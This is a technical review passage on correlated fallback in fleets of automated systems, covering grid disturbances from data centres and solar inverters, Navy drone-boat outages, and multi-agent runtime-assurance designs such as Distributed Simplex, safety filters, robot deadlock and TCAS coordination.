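PJM, which runs the regional grid, reports another loss of about 1,500 MW in February 2025 and one of about 3,800 MW on 22 July 2026, the largest in its history. In July 2026 a single line fault caused data centres drawing 2,970 MW to switch to backup power. This raised the voltage, which caused a cascade in which a further 1,099 MW disconnected. Each megawatt in the first wave caused about 0.37 more to disconnect, well below the one-for-one rate at which a cascade can sustain itself. PJM restored the balance between supply and demand within nine minutes.

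Regulators are still working on the problem. In July 2026, six days before the largest event, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission ordered NERC to submit its first enforceable standards for such sites by the end of the year. Those standards will not yet require data centres to stay connected ("ride through") during brief disturbances. PJM expects that requirement in 2027. Texas already has ride-through rules, which took effect in August 2026.

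In Power Magazine's *3 GW Off PJM, Again* (2026), Shalin Savalia, who designs data-centre power systems at Amazon Web Services, argues that "no individual setting was wrong". Data centres set cautious thresholds because switching to batteries costs almost nothing and dropping a rack of servers costs a great deal. The industry then copied its designs from campus to campus. Savalia wants it to abandon counting schemes that keep a site off the grid for hours, and wants utilities to publish their reclosing sequences so that engineers can allow for them. He concedes that riding through disturbances has costs and that some existing equipment cannot do it.

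### The Blue Cut fire, 2016

On 16 August 2016, during the Blue Cut wildfire in southern California, faults on transmission lines caused solar plants across the region to stop supplying power. NERC's *1,200 MW Fault Induced Solar Photovoltaic Resource Interruption Disturbance Report* (2017) analysed the loss. Solar panels feed the grid through inverters, which convert direct current into alternating current, and each inverter has a monitor that can shut it off.

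According to ESIG's *The Bluecut Fire and the Inadvertent Loss of 1200 MW*, a blog post from a group of power-system engineers, some inverters shut off because they misread the frequency. Others were set to stop whenever the voltage fell below 90% or rose above 110% of normal.

The frequency rule accounted for more of the loss. Bauer (2023), in *Blue Cut Fire and Canyon 2 Fire Disturbance Analyses*, attributed about 700 MW to inverters that registered a frequency below 57 Hz and tripped, when the grid's actual frequency was 59.87 Hz. One cycle lasts 16.7 milliseconds at 60 Hz and 17.5 at 57 Hz. If an inverter judged the frequency from a single cycle, a fault that stretched that cycle by just under a millisecond would look like a grid-wide drop to below 57 Hz.

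Bauer lists 26 large solar sites with inverters from ten manufacturers, so buying from different suppliers did not keep the plants from tripping together. A whole industry can share a threshold, as in Germany, where a rule would have switched solar panels off together at 50.2 Hz.

When solar plants disconnect, the grid loses supply and its frequency falls, which is the condition their monitors are meant to detect. If enough plants disconnect because of a false alarm, they could help cause a real low-frequency event, although this did not happen in 2016.

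NERC followed its report with an alert to the industry about inverter settings, but the problem recurred. NERC's *April and May 2018 Fault-Induced Solar PV Resource Disturbances Report* (2019) covers two more events in southern California in which solar plants dropped out after a line fault. PJM approved voluntary ride-through guidelines for wind and solar plants in 2019, and a PJM official now compares the data centres' sensitivity to that of those early inverters.

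### Navy drone boats and the military record

In August 2025 the US Navy was testing uncrewed boats off California when Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet service, suffered a global outage. The outage left two dozen boats drifting for almost an hour, according to internal Navy documents described in a Reuters story carried by Business Recorder, *Starlink outage hit drone tests, exposing Pentagon's growing reliance on SpaceX*. It is unclear from the public account whether a monitor on each boat detected the lost link and stopped the engine, or whether the boats drifted because they had no commands to follow. Only the first would strictly be a fallback.

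In tests four months earlier, the Starlink connection had already struggled to carry the data needed to control several boats and aerial drones at once. NDTV's *Starlink outage hitting US drone tests exposes Pentagon dependence on SpaceX* quotes a Navy safety report on its limits "under multiple-vehicle load". As with Amazon's caches, testing a single unit would probably not have revealed the problem.

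There appears to be no well-documented public case of many armed drones losing satellite navigation or their radio links and falling back together. That is weak evidence that it has not happened, because a force has good reason to hide such an event. An opponent could learn from a published account which signal to attack.

### Comparing the cases

| Case | Stimulus | Main source of correlation | Did each unit meet its specification? |
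|---|---|---|---|
| San Francisco | Dark traffic signals | Shared remote staff | Apparently yes |
| Wuhan | Unknown | Probably shared software or a central service | Unknown |
| Virginia, 2024 | Six voltage dips | Shared counting rule | Yes |
| Blue Cut fire | Line faults | Shared thresholds and a shared measurement error | It tripped as set, often on a false reading |
| Navy boats | Satellite outage | Shared communications service | Unknown |

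The entries for San Francisco and Virginia are based on the timing of events. Waymo's cars had been encountering dark traffic signals for five hours before the trouble began, so the signals alone cannot explain the mass stop. The change at 5 p.m. was a longer queue for help. In Virginia, most of the demand stayed connected through two deep voltage dips and disconnected at the third, as the counting rule would predict. More staff or fewer requests would have helped Waymo, whereas the data centres needed different settings.

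Where it is possible to tell, most units did what their designers intended, with the main exception being the inverters that misread the frequency. These events are therefore hard to find from inside a fleet. Savalia notes that a data centre's own event log shows no problem when the site moves smoothly to backup power, and Waymo could truthfully report that its cars handled the vast majority of dark signals correctly. The problems appeared in records kept by others, such as ambulance times in San Francisco and grid frequency in Virginia.

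The harm also grew with fleet size, after smaller events that had seemed manageable. Waymo's confirmation requests had worked during earlier outages. Virginia's grid absorbed two losses of 1,500 MW before it lost 3,800 MW. In June 2025, six months before the blackout, San Francisco's dispatchers had already needed five calls and 38 minutes on Waymo's hotline during another emergency. An exercise with a dozen armed drones may be similarly reassuring but a poor guide to what a thousand would do.

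The civilian record supports a limited inference about armed fleets. Correlated fallback happens to well-funded operators without an attack and often without a broken part, and a military fleet whose units share software, thresholds and links would be exposed in the same way. The record cannot be used to estimate the rate of such events, or the correlation in the one-factor model, because the events are known only through the disruption they caused and nobody counts the stimuli that passed unnoticed.

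The civilian cases also happened in friendlier conditions than those of a war. Nobody chose when the San Francisco blackout would happen, and people nearby helped clear it up, including firefighters who moved cars by hand. A jammer could cut a fleet's links for much longer than the Starlink outage lasted. A Navy test ended after an hour adrift, but in combat an opponent could attack during that hour.

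None of these fleets faced an adversary with its own monitors. Civilian evidence on automated rivals comes mostly from financial markets, especially the flash crash of 2010. The closest parallel among the fleets is Virginia in 2024, where two protection schemes with different owners clashed because nobody had coordinated their timing. Investigators could later ask the data centres' owners how their equipment was set, whereas opposing forces keep such settings secret.

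## Distributed Simplex: proving safety when every unit has its own switch

An owner who controls every machine in a group can avoid the kind of clash seen in Virginia by giving every unit the same switching rule and proving that the rule keeps the group safe. The fullest attempt at this is the Distributed Simplex Architecture, which Mehmood and colleagues released in 2020 and revised for a journal in 2022. Each unit has its own advanced controller, baseline controller and decision module. Each unit observes only its neighbours and decides on its own when to switch to the baseline controller, so some units may be in fallback while others are not.

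### Coordinated switching inside one machine

Distributed Simplex extends the single-machine Simplex of Sha and colleagues. Phan and colleagues had earlier faced a similar problem within their rover, whose navigation must fall back whenever its planner does. They ensure this with a hard-wired signal from the planner to the navigation, and call the method coordinated switching.

The alternative was a single decision module that chose a controller for every component. The designer would then need a separate set of recoverable states for each combination of advanced and baseline controllers. A machine with n Simplex components has 2ⁿ combinations, or 1,024 for ten components and more than a billion for thirty. Contracts avoid this because each component's switching rule depends only on what the other components guarantee.

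In a simulation, the rover turned back with 29.07 units of charge out of 100 and reached the power station with 0.07 left. The threshold wasted almost no charge, but the simulation assumed that the rover moved and measured its position without error. Separate vehicles have no wire to carry a signal between them, so Distributed Simplex replaces the signal with a calculation that both neighbours can do for themselves.

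### The barrier function for a pair

Two vehicles heading towards each other are like the vehicle and the wall, except that the wall can brake too. Suppose each can accelerate or brake at up to ā. If both brake, their closing speed Δv falls at a rate of 2ā, and they stop closing after a distance of Δv²/4ā. The pair is recoverable if this distance fits into the gap D between them and still leaves the minimum separation d:

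D − Δv²/4ā ≥ d.

Mehmood and colleagues rearrange this into a control barrier function for the pair:

h = √(4ā(D − d)) − Δv.

The square root is the highest closing speed from which the pair could still stop in time, and h is that speed minus the actual closing speed. In the flocking test, ā is 5, d is 2 and the control period is 0.1 seconds. If distances are in metres, two units 4 metres apart can stop in time from a closing speed of √40, or 6.32 m/s, so h is 1.32 at a closing speed of 5 m/s and 2.32 at 4 m/s.

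A barrier function turns a demand about the whole future into a condition on the present command:

dh/dt ≥ −α(h),

where α is zero when h is zero and increases with h. A pair with a large reserve may use it up quickly, a pair with a small one must use it slowly, and a pair with none may not lose any more. If the condition always holds, h never becomes negative. Mehmood and colleagues set α(h) = γh³. With γ = 0.5, the value in a later test, h may fall at 1.16 per second when it is 1.32, but at only 0.06 per second when it is 0.5.

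### Splitting the constraint in half

For two units 4 metres apart and closing at 5 m/s, the shrinking gap alone makes h fall at 7.9 per second. Each m/s² of braking by either unit reduces that rate by 1 per second. The condition allows h to fall at up to 1.16 per second, so the units' combined braking must be at least about 6.7 m/s².

A central controller could tell one unit to brake at 5 m/s² and the other at 1.7 m/s². Units that decide separately would have to negotiate such a split, perhaps over several rounds of messages. Distributed Simplex instead gives each unit half of the constraint, so each must brake at about 3.4 m/s² or more. If both do, their combined braking is sufficient. The rule also forbids some safe combinations, including 5 and 1.7, which Mehmood and colleagues accept in order to avoid negotiation.

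A unit with several neighbours has one half-constraint for each. Its admissible commands are those that satisfy all of them at once.

### The baseline controller and the two switching tests

In fallback, a unit chooses the admissible command that raises its barrier functions fastest. It weights each pair by 1/h, so a neighbour with h = 0.5 counts four times as much as one with h = 2. The unit has no access to its neighbours' next commands, so it compares its options assuming that they hold their speed. Every expression is linear in the unit's own command, so this is a linear program, which a computer can solve within a control period.

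For the forward switch, the decision module calculates how far h could fall in one control period if both units gave the worst possible commands. If h is below that threshold, the unit trips. In the head-on case, the worst commands are for both units to accelerate towards each other at 5 m/s². That adds 10 to the 7.9, so h could fall at 17.9 per second, or by 1.79 in one period. Since h is 1.32, the units trip. At a closing speed of 4 m/s, the threshold is 1.63 and h is 2.32, so they don't trip.

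For the return switch, h must exceed m times the threshold. Mehmood, Stoller and colleagues (2021), in *Collision-Free 3D Flocking Using the Distributed Simplex Architecture*, used m = 2. With that value, and with both units braking as hard as they can, the encounter runs like this:

| Time (s) | Distance (m) | Closing speed (m/s) | h | Trips below | Returns above |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.00 | 5 | 1.32 | 1.79 | 3.58 |
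| 0.1 | 3.55 | 4 | 1.57 | 1.72 | 3.44 |
| 0.2 | 3.20 | 3 | 1.90 | 1.61 | 3.22 |
| 0.3 | 2.95 | 2 | 2.36 | 1.46 | 2.92 |
| 0.4 | 2.80 | 1 | 3.00 | 1.25 | 2.50 |

The advanced controllers regain control after 0.4 seconds. With m = 1 they would have regained it after 0.2 seconds, while the units were still closing at 3 m/s.

### Fallback that is correlated by design

Both units put the same distance and closing speed into the same formula, so they get the same h and the same threshold and trip in the same step. If no other unit is nearby, they also recover in the same step. In the 2020 design, fallback is deliberately correlated between neighbours.

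The 2022 version loosens this link because each unit tests the command its own advanced controller has just proposed and assumes worst-case behaviour only from its neighbours. In the head-on case, a unit that proposes to brake at 5 m/s² needs an h of at least 0.79 to carry on, while one that proposes to accelerate at 5 m/s² needs 1.79. With h at 1.32, only the unit proposing to accelerate trips. However, identical advanced controllers in mirror-image positions tend to propose mirror-image commands, so two units with the same software may still trip together.

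### The safety theorem

The theorem covers a group in which every unit runs the scheme and every pair starts in a recoverable state. No two units ever come closer than the minimum distance. The proof is by induction over control periods, as for a single machine, but it has to deal with pairs in three conditions:

- If neither unit is in fallback, both have just passed the forward test, so even the worst commands cannot make h negative before the next check.
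- If both are in fallback, each keeps to its half of the constraint, and the halves add up to the whole.
- If only one is in fallback, the other has just passed the forward test. That test allowed for the worst its neighbour could do, which includes anything the neighbour's baseline controller might order.

Mixed pairs arise easily. Suppose A and B are on a collision course while C flies near B at a safe distance. A and B trip but C does not, so B and C form a mixed pair, which C's own test protects. If B swerves towards C to avoid A, C may trip as well. The theorem permits this cascade because it guarantees the distances between units but does not limit how many of them fall back.

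The guarantee depends on the assumptions that all units are identical, use the same rule, and exactly measure the position and velocity of every neighbour within a large enough radius. In the flocking test, two units just out of range could move 0.5 metres closer together in one period, then need 1.25 metres to stop and 2 metres of separation, so the radius must exceed 3.75 metres. Mehmood and colleagues used 4 metres.

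In 2020, Mehmood and colleagues described their assumption of simultaneous updating as a simplification that could be relaxed. In 2022 they called it necessary, because two half-constraints protect a pair only if both units apply them at the same time. The 2022 theorem also requires that the baseline controller's optimisation always has a solution, which the original theorem did not.

Every unit must also obey the scheme. The forward test allows for a neighbour's worst behaviour for only one control period, after which the unit relies on the neighbour to trip too. If one of the two head-on units ignores the rule and keeps its speed, the other can brake and then retreat at full strength and still end up 1.5 metres away, closer than the 2-metre limit allows.

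### Two gaps between the proof and a real control loop

The forward test has a small flaw, as the encounter in the table shows. Suppose that at 0.4 seconds, when the advanced controllers regain control, both units accelerate towards each other as hard as they can. At 0.5 seconds they are 2.65 metres apart and closing at 2 m/s. They pass the test because h is 1.61 and the threshold is 1.55. At 0.6 seconds they are 2.40 metres apart and closing at 3 m/s, and h is −0.17. Even if they now brake fully, they will come within 1.95 metres of each other.

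The test fails because it multiplies h's rate of fall at the start of the period by the length of the period, but h falls faster as the units approach. Computing the worst possible next state exactly, as in the wall example, would have made the units switch at 0.5 seconds. Mehmood and colleagues acknowledged in 2022 that their approximation leaves an error, which they could bound but had not yet. In this example the error is 5 centimetres and arises only when both units issue extreme commands, so designers can cover it with a slightly larger threshold. The theorem as stated is still slightly stronger than the test supports.

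The halving has a similar weakness. In *Safeguarding Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Connected and Automated Vehicles*, Xu, Sayed and Alrifaee (2026) point out that such a split is exact only in continuous time. The two vehicles' motions interact over a finite control period, so the vehicles can both satisfy their halves of the constraint and still violate the whole. The paper criticises a related design, but the same objection applies to Distributed Simplex when both units of a pair are in fallback.

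### What the tests found

All the published tests are simulations. In the 2020 flocking test, 15 units flew for 50 seconds under an advanced controller with three rules: keep apart from close neighbours, move towards the centre of the group and match its velocity. Without Distributed Simplex, units repeatedly came too close together until the flock settled at about 40 seconds. With it, no units came too close and the flock settled at about 18 seconds. On average, the units spent 2.47% of their time in fallback.

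That average comes to about 18.5 seconds of fallback summed across all units, which could mean one unit at a time for 18.5 seconds or all 15 at once for 1.2 seconds. The first would hardly disturb a mission, but the second would briefly stop the whole fleet. As with the one-factor model, the average does not show how correlated the fallbacks are.

The second test put four units on collision courses through four rows of waypoints, with an advanced controller that ignored the other units. All four reached their waypoints and stayed safely apart. The 2022 version repeated this with eight units and ran the flocking test 100 times. Fallback took up 3.44% of the time, and no units collided.

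A crowded flock of 30 units did worse, with at least one collision in 27 of 100 runs. The collisions happened because the half-constraints of a unit's neighbours sometimes left it with no admissible command, though only in about 0.02% of fallback states. Mehmood and colleagues then added a second trigger, which trips a unit when its set of admissible commands becomes small. With a moderate setting, one run in 100 had a collision, and with a stricter one, none did. Time in fallback rose from 4.79% to 6.80% with the moderate setting and 9.38% with the stricter one.

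The third test was a microgrid, a small electricity network that can run on its own. Inverters at four of its six nodes had to keep their voltage from falling more than 0.4 below its normal value or rising more than 0.2 above it, measured as fractions of the rated voltage. All four stayed within these limits throughout a two-second simulation. At one node, the voltage rose until the inverter switched to its baseline controller, which brought the voltage down before the advanced controller took over again. Each switch caused a sudden jump in voltage.

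Of these tests, the microgrid is the closest to the Blue Cut fire, but its simulated inverters fell back to supplying a different amount of power, whereas many of those in California stopped supplying any. When many units trip together, a baseline controller that only changes a unit's setting is less dangerous than one that switches the unit off.

The 2021 test sent eight units around box-shaped obstacles in three dimensions. None collided, and fallback rose to 7.8% of the time.

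### If the whole fleet trips

The theorem holds even if every unit is in fallback at once. Both units in each pair then keep to their halves, and no two units collide as long as every baseline controller can find an admissible command. This matters because a proof for a single machine does not cover a neighbour that is also in fallback.

The mission may fail even if no units collide. When Mehmood and colleagues ran the flock entirely under its baseline controllers, it broke apart because each unit moved safely out of its neighbours' range. Breaking apart would be a failure for a group carrying a load, holding a radio relay or escorting a ship. The theorem also does not protect anyone outside the group. If 500 cars stopped in a storm without touching each other, they would satisfy it even if they blocked ambulances.

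The theorem also doesn't give the probability that a given share of the group will trip. That probability depends on how tightly the operator packs the units and what disturbs them, because the thresholds depend on distances and speeds. An operator can use Distributed Simplex to rule out collisions during a mass fallback, but would still need fleet data to estimate how often mass fallbacks will happen.

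### Black-Box Simplex and the cost of switching everyone

Black-Box Simplex instead uses one decision module, which checks and stores a joint recovery plan for all the units. The check covers every pair of units along the whole plan, so the case it verifies in advance is a fallback by the entire group. The drawback is that the module needs the state and planned commands of every unit.

Mehmood and colleagues tested this on groups of simulated F-16s in 2021. The baseline controller was a set of neural networks that engineers had compressed from the tables of a collision-avoidance system for drones. Each aircraft ran the networks against every other aircraft and followed the advice for the closest one. Without the check, two aircraft collided. With it, 15 aircraft crossed a circle in a roundabout-like pattern and stayed at least 1,500 feet apart.

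A joint plan's weakness is that one conflict sends every unit back to the stored version. Sheikhi, Mehmood and colleagues (2025) tested this in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Multi-Agent CPS*, using robots that start around a circle and must reach the opposite side. The baseline controller pushes the robots outwards, away from their goals. With many robots, the whole group repeatedly fell back, regained control, moved inwards and met a new conflict. They compared this to a livelock, in which a system stays busy without making progress.

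Their remedy was command blending. When a plan fails the check, the module picks one robot from a conflicting pair, returns only that robot to its stored commands, and checks again. It repeats this until the mixture passes. In the worst case every robot ends up on the stored plan, which the module already knows to be safe. They ran each size of group 20 times and counted the robots that had arrived by the end:

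| Robots | Arrived when all switch together | Arrived with blending |
|---|---|---|
| 11 | 42% | 100% |
| 12 | 8% | 99% |
| 13 | 0% | 94% |
| 14 | 0% | 88% |
| 15 | 0% | 80% |
| 16 | 0% | 59% |

In a separate demonstration, all 12 robots arrived without blending, after the module had rejected ten plans. This single good run was not representative of the 8% average.

The table gives unusually direct evidence that correlated fallback harms a cooperating group. All the robots run under the same safety check, but the number that fall back for each conflict differs. When all the robots switched together, adding one robot to a group of 12 brought arrivals to zero. Blending delays the decline but doesn't prevent it, since two in five robots still failed to arrive in a group of 16. It also takes more computing time, because the module may have to repeat the check once for every robot. Sheikhi and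 colleagues add that blending may not suit tasks that all the units must complete together or not at all.

### Distributed filters in 2025 and 2026

Several later designs use safety filters, which adjust a risky command just enough to make it safe rather than switching to a separate controller. These designs differ mainly in what each unit must know or assume about the others.

In *Distributed Risk-Sensitive Safety Filters for Uncertain Discrete-Time Systems* (Lederer, Noorani and Krause, 2025), each unit assumes that all the others will act in the worst possible way. If at least one unit can find a command that is safe under that assumption, the whole group is safe in that step, whatever the others do. If no unit can, each one works this out independently from the same shared data, so all of them fall back without needing a signal and stay close to a policy that the designers already know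 to be safe.

The guaranteed probability of staying safe over a given number of steps depends on a margin ε. Lederer and colleagues set ε to zero in their simulations, and with that value their formula guarantees nothing beyond the first step. The good simulation results are therefore evidence about the method's performance, not its proof. The method also requires every unit to know the state of the whole group, and its collision test used at most four units.

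In the design by Xu and colleagues, the vehicles share more information, with each broadcasting its state and route once per control period. Each vehicle's filter accepts a command only if all the vehicles could then brake to a standstill along their routes without a collision, which ensures that a safe command also exists in the next period. In a simulation based on recorded roundabout traffic, with 1,264 human-driven vehicles, the filtered controllers cut median travel time by 14% compared with the human drivers and caused no collisions. The proof assumes that all the automated vehicles cooperate and that their messages arrive reliably and without delay.

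Guarantees are harder to obtain when units do not share their plans. *Decentralized Contingency MPC based on Safe Sets for Nonlinear Multi-agent Collision Avoidance* (2026) considers units that see each other's current positions but exchange no plans, and describes strong guarantees as a continuing challenge when units must also plan several steps ahead. According to *Distributed Predictive Control Barrier Functions* (2026), some earlier filters may find that no safe command exists when units join or leave a group. The paper proposes a filter that also steers a group back to safety after it has left the safe set.

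Other work replaces the equal split. Suppose one of the two head-on units can brake at only 3 m/s² and the other at 5. Together they must brake at about 6.9 m/s² and could manage 8, but the weaker unit cannot supply its half of about 3.5. Sah and Keshavan (2026), in *Exact Feasibility Certification and Optimal Responsibility Allocation for Multi-Robot CBF Safety Filters*, divide each shared constraint so that the unit with the least room to manoeuvre has as much room as possible. In 160 pairs of simulated runs comparing this with an existing way of dividing the constraints, the share of control steps in which some robot had no safe command fell from about 50% to 6.2%, and the number of runs that broke a safety limit fell from 118 to 24.

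## When individually safe fallbacks conflict or deadlock

Distributed Simplex depends on every unit applying the same rule to the same neighbour at the same moment. Machines from different makers may share no such rule, even if they are equally designed to avoid harm. Each machine's fallback can then be sound on its own, but together the fallbacks can cause a crash or leave every machine stuck.

### Two cars and one free lane

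*Automatic Generation of Communication Requirements for Enforcing Multi-Agent Safety* (Kim, Arcak and colleagues, 2018) describes two cars that face each other in the same lane, with one other lane free. Each car can stay or switch. If exactly one switches, they pass safely. If both stay or both switch, they still face each other in the same lane.

Kim and colleagues write C(x) for the set of joint actions that are safe when the system is in state x. Here it has two members:

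C(x) = {(stay, switch), (switch, stay)}.

Each car controls only its own steering, so it needs a list of its own acceptable actions. To get this list, Kim and colleagues project C(x) onto each car, collecting every action of that car that appears in at least one safe pair. Both actions appear for both cars, so each car's list is {stay, switch}. If the cars choose separately from these lists, they can produce four combinations, two of which are crashes. The product of the projections always contains C(x), but it often also contains unsafe combinations.

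This also affects blame. An action outside a car's projection is reckless or malicious, because nothing the other car does could make it safe. In the lane example, neither car took such an action. Each action would have been safe if the other car had made the matching choice, so Kim and colleagues conclude that an investigator could fault only the failure to negotiate.

Identical software makes things worse, because two cars following the same fixed rule make the same choice and crash every time. If each switches at random with probability p, they crash with probability p² + (1−p)², which is never below one half. A convention that assigns the two cars different actions prevents the crash. Under "keep right", the car whose right-hand lane is free switches, and the other stays because it is already on its own right. This works without communication as long as both cars follow the same convention.

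The halved constraints in Distributed Simplex avoid this problem for braking, but a lane change can't be split the same way because there is no useful action midway between staying in the lane and switching. Any rule that always works must assign the two cars different roles.

### Three vehicles, with every pair safe

Suppose drone B hovers while drones A and C approach it from opposite sides at 5 m/s. A and C are each 4 metres from B. All three drones can accelerate at up to 5 m/s² and must stay at least 2 metres apart. If A and B were alone, A could brake while B backed away, and they would stop closing when 2.75 metres apart. The same holds for B and C. A and C are 8 metres apart and could stop 3 metres apart. Every pair is therefore in a recoverable state.

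With all three drones together, A and C end up 3 metres apart even at full braking. B needs 2 metres on each side, so one of the gaps will be too small whatever B does along that line. The drones could escape by moving sideways, but not in a narrow corridor. The 2022 proof for Distributed Simplex excludes such cases by assuming that every unit in fallback can find an admissible command.

*Resolving Conflicting Constraints in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Layered Safety* (Choi, Aloor and colleagues, 2025) uses the established term "leaky corner" for states that are safe for every pair of vehicles but not for the group. Room to move sideways does not always help. The paper's simulated air taxis fly on wings at 60 knots or more, so they cannot stop, and they turn slowly. Two of them that start near the edge of their safe set pass each other safely, each using its own safety filter.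 When a third joins, the separation falls below the minimum, even though every pair starts inside its safe set and all three try to avoid a collision.

An engineer could in principle compute the true safe set for three aircraft, but the computation grows steeply with the number of aircraft. A pair has five relevant variables, and Choi and colleagues needed up to an hour on a graphics processor to solve that case. Three aircraft have nine, which makes the problem about six million times larger on a grid with 50 points per variable.

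*Decentralized CBF-based Safety Filters for Collision Avoidance of Cooperative Missile Systems* (2025) uses "leaky corner" for a milder case, in which a vehicle's rules leave it no admissible command although the group could still keep apart. Suppose A and C were flying at only 4.2 m/s. If both brake fully while B hovers, each stops about 2.2 metres from B, which is safe. But under the halving rule with γ = 0.5, B must supply half the avoidance for each pair, so it would have to accelerate at about 0.9 m/s² in opposite directions at once. The proposed remedy is to enforce the most urgent constraint strictly and relax the others. That works when one neighbour is approaching fast and another is far away, but it does little for B because its two neighbours are equally urgent.

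Choi and colleagues try to keep aircraft out of leaky corners. They prove that an aircraft has no conflicting constraints if at most one neighbour is close enough to endanger it by behaving as badly as possible. For a minimum separation of 2,200 feet, they calculate this danger range as 4,600 feet. They train the air taxis' controller with a penalty for having more than one neighbour inside it.

The results were mixed. When eight air taxis merged into one corridor, near-collisions made up 0.021% of the recorded moments, compared with 0.055% for a controller trained without the filter or the penalty. The average trip also fell from 676 to 451 seconds. When 16 aircraft flew where two corridors crossed, the shares were almost the same, at 0.056% and 0.058%. The proof covers conflicts only from one aircraft's point of view, and Choi and colleagues acknowledge that their formal guarantee applies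 only to pairs of aircraft.

### One monitor or five

*Run Time Assurance for Autonomous Spacecraft Inspection* (Dunlap, van Wijk and Hobbs, 2023), a study for the US Air Force Research Laboratory, measured the benefit of coordination among five small spacecraft, called deputies, that inspect a sixth. The deputies must not collide, stray more than a kilometre away, move too fast, or point their sensors at the Sun. They must also remain on a safe path if their thrusters fail.

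In the centralised version, a single safety filter sets every deputy's command. In the decentralised version, each deputy has its own filter, which has access to the other deputies' positions and velocities but not their upcoming commands. Dunlap and colleagues first ran each version once for 3,000 seconds, with a main controller built to break the limits. Both kept every deputy within the limits.

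They then ran a Monte Carlo test, simulating each version for 500 seconds from the same 2,000 randomly sampled starting points. A run failed if any deputy broke a limit or if a filter could not find a safe command. The centralised version never failed. The decentralised version failed in 181 runs (9.05%), although the single demonstration had shown no sign of these failures.

The centralised version handled the same 181 starts with the same thrusters, so those situations were recoverable. All the failures involved one rule, which forbids a deputy from any position where looking at another deputy would point its sensor at the Sun. Each filter calculated its margin as though the deputy could use full thrust to avoid a violation. A deputy facing two conflicting limits could not use full thrust for either, and the other deputies had no information that they should make room. The centralised filter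 could adjust several deputies at once.

Dunlap and colleagues suggest changing how quickly a deputy may use up its margin, or relaxing or dropping the Sun rule when necessary. They tested only dropping the rule, after which the decentralised version also succeeded in all 2,000 runs. Dropping a rule about hypothetical sensor pointing is reasonable, but a designer could not drop the rule against collisions.

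Even with no failures in 2,000 trials, the true failure rate for such starts could be as high as about 0.15%. During these runs, no main controller was pushing the deputies toward unsafe states. The decentralised filters were also designed together, and filters from five different makers might do worse, although nobody appears to have run that comparison.

### How robots lock each other in place

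Vehicles that can stop can also fail by deadlocking: every robot stands still short of its goal, and its safety filter prevents it from moving on. *The Before, During and After of Multi-Robot Deadlock* (Grover, Liu and Sycara, 2022) explains why this happens.

Take two robots that approach each other on a line, each with its goal beyond the other. Their safety filters let each robot close in at a speed of no more than

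γ(D² − d²)/4D,

where D is the distance between them, d is the minimum distance and γ sets how cautious the filters are. With d = 1 metre and γ = 1 per second, the limits are as follows.

| Distance between robots (m) | Top approach speed for each (m/s) |
|---|---|
| 3 | 0.67 |
| 2 | 0.38 |
| 1.5 | 0.21 |
| 1.1 | 0.05 |
| 1.01 | 0.005 |

The robots slow down as they approach and settle 1 metre apart. Each main controller still commands its robot to go forward, and each filter cancels that command. Neither command has a sideways component, so neither robot goes around the other.

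Grover and colleagues describe the result as a balance of forces. The goal pulls each robot forward, and every neighbour at the minimum distance pushes it back. When the pushes cancel the pull, the robot stops short of its goal, even though the filters have kept it safe. Deadlock therefore occurs on the boundary of the safe set, where any further approach would break the safety limit.

They proved that two robots in line will deadlock however strongly each controller steers towards its goal, even if one robot is set to be more aggressive than the other. They also proved that three identical robots will deadlock if they start at the corners of an equilateral triangle and each must reach the point opposite.

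Perfect symmetry is rare in practice. Grover and colleagues found that two wheeled robots deadlocked only when exactly aligned, and sensor noise made that so hard to arrange that they had to simulate the starting position. Three real robots did deadlock in the laboratory. The number of possible deadlocked arrangements also grows quickly with group size, from 4 for three robots to 18 for four, with a lower bound of almost two million for ten.

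To escape, the robots detect that they have stopped, circle each other at the minimum distance until they have swapped places, and then drive to their goals. Grover and colleagues proved that a pair which does this will not deadlock again, and they extended the method to three robots. The robots must agree on which direction to circle. If one circled clockwise and the other anticlockwise, both would shift to the same side and still face each other, as in the lane example.

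Zhang, Lyu and colleagues (2025) write in *Adaptive Deadlock Avoidance for Decentralized Multi-agent Systems via CBF-inspired Risk Measurement* that the theory behind this escape holds only for up to three robots, and that the common alternative, a small random push, does not guarantee that the deadlock won't return. In their design, each robot calculates how crowded its surroundings are and, when the risk is high, temporarily steers as if its goal had rotated. They tested it in simulations and on real robots.

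Constraints that would bring a group of ground robots to a standstill would force fixed-wing aircraft to break one of them, because the aircraft must keep flying.

### Coordinated advisories and the Überlingen collision

Airliners solve the lane problem with a shared protocol. The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS) tracks nearby aircraft through their transponders and, shortly before a predicted collision, instructs the pilots to climb or descend. The safe combinations have the same form as in the lane example, since one aircraft must climb and the other descend.

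The two units therefore coordinate. When one selects a climb, it sends the other a message that rules out climbing. If both select the same direction at the same moment, the aircraft with the higher transponder address reverses its choice. The address is unrelated to safety, but it always breaks the tie because no two aircraft share one.

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev Tu-154 passenger jet and a Boeing 757 freighter were flying at the same altitude on crossing paths near Überlingen in southern Germany. The air traffic controller in Zurich noticed the conflict late and told the Tupolev to descend. Seconds later, TCAS instructed the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend. The Boeing's crew followed TCAS. The Tupolev's crew kept following the controller, who did not know what TCAS had advised. Both aircraft descended and collided, killing all 71 people on board.

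The controller's instruction would have been safe if the Boeing had stayed level, and the TCAS advisories would have been safe if both crews had followed them, but mixing the two plans was dangerous. The Tupolev's crew did not act recklessly in Kim and colleagues' sense, because a descent was safe as long as the Boeing did not descend too. The equipment on both aircraft had coordinated correctly, but the protocol also depended on both crews following its advice.

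In their 2004 report, the German investigators found that the rules on using TCAS were incomplete and partly contradictory. It was unclear whether pilots should obey TCAS or the controller. Under international rules, pilots must now follow TCAS even against a controller's instruction. A later version of the software is also better at detecting when one aircraft is moving against its advisory, and can then reverse the other aircraft's advisory.

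Choi and colleagues note that TCAS and its successor, ACAS X, rely on the assumption that a conflict involves no more than two aircraft. Air traffic control normally ensures this by keeping aircraft apart long before TCAS has to act. Dense fleets of drones or air taxis may not have that protection.

### Assigning each pair's duty to one vehicle

Several methods from 2025 and 2026 extend the idea to larger groups by deciding, for each pair, which vehicle must keep the two apart. *Capability-Aware Heterogeneous Control Barrier Functions for Decentralized Multi-Robot Safe Navigation* (2026) drops the equal split of responsibility, as Sah and Keshavan do, and bases each robot's share on how hard it can accelerate away from the other.

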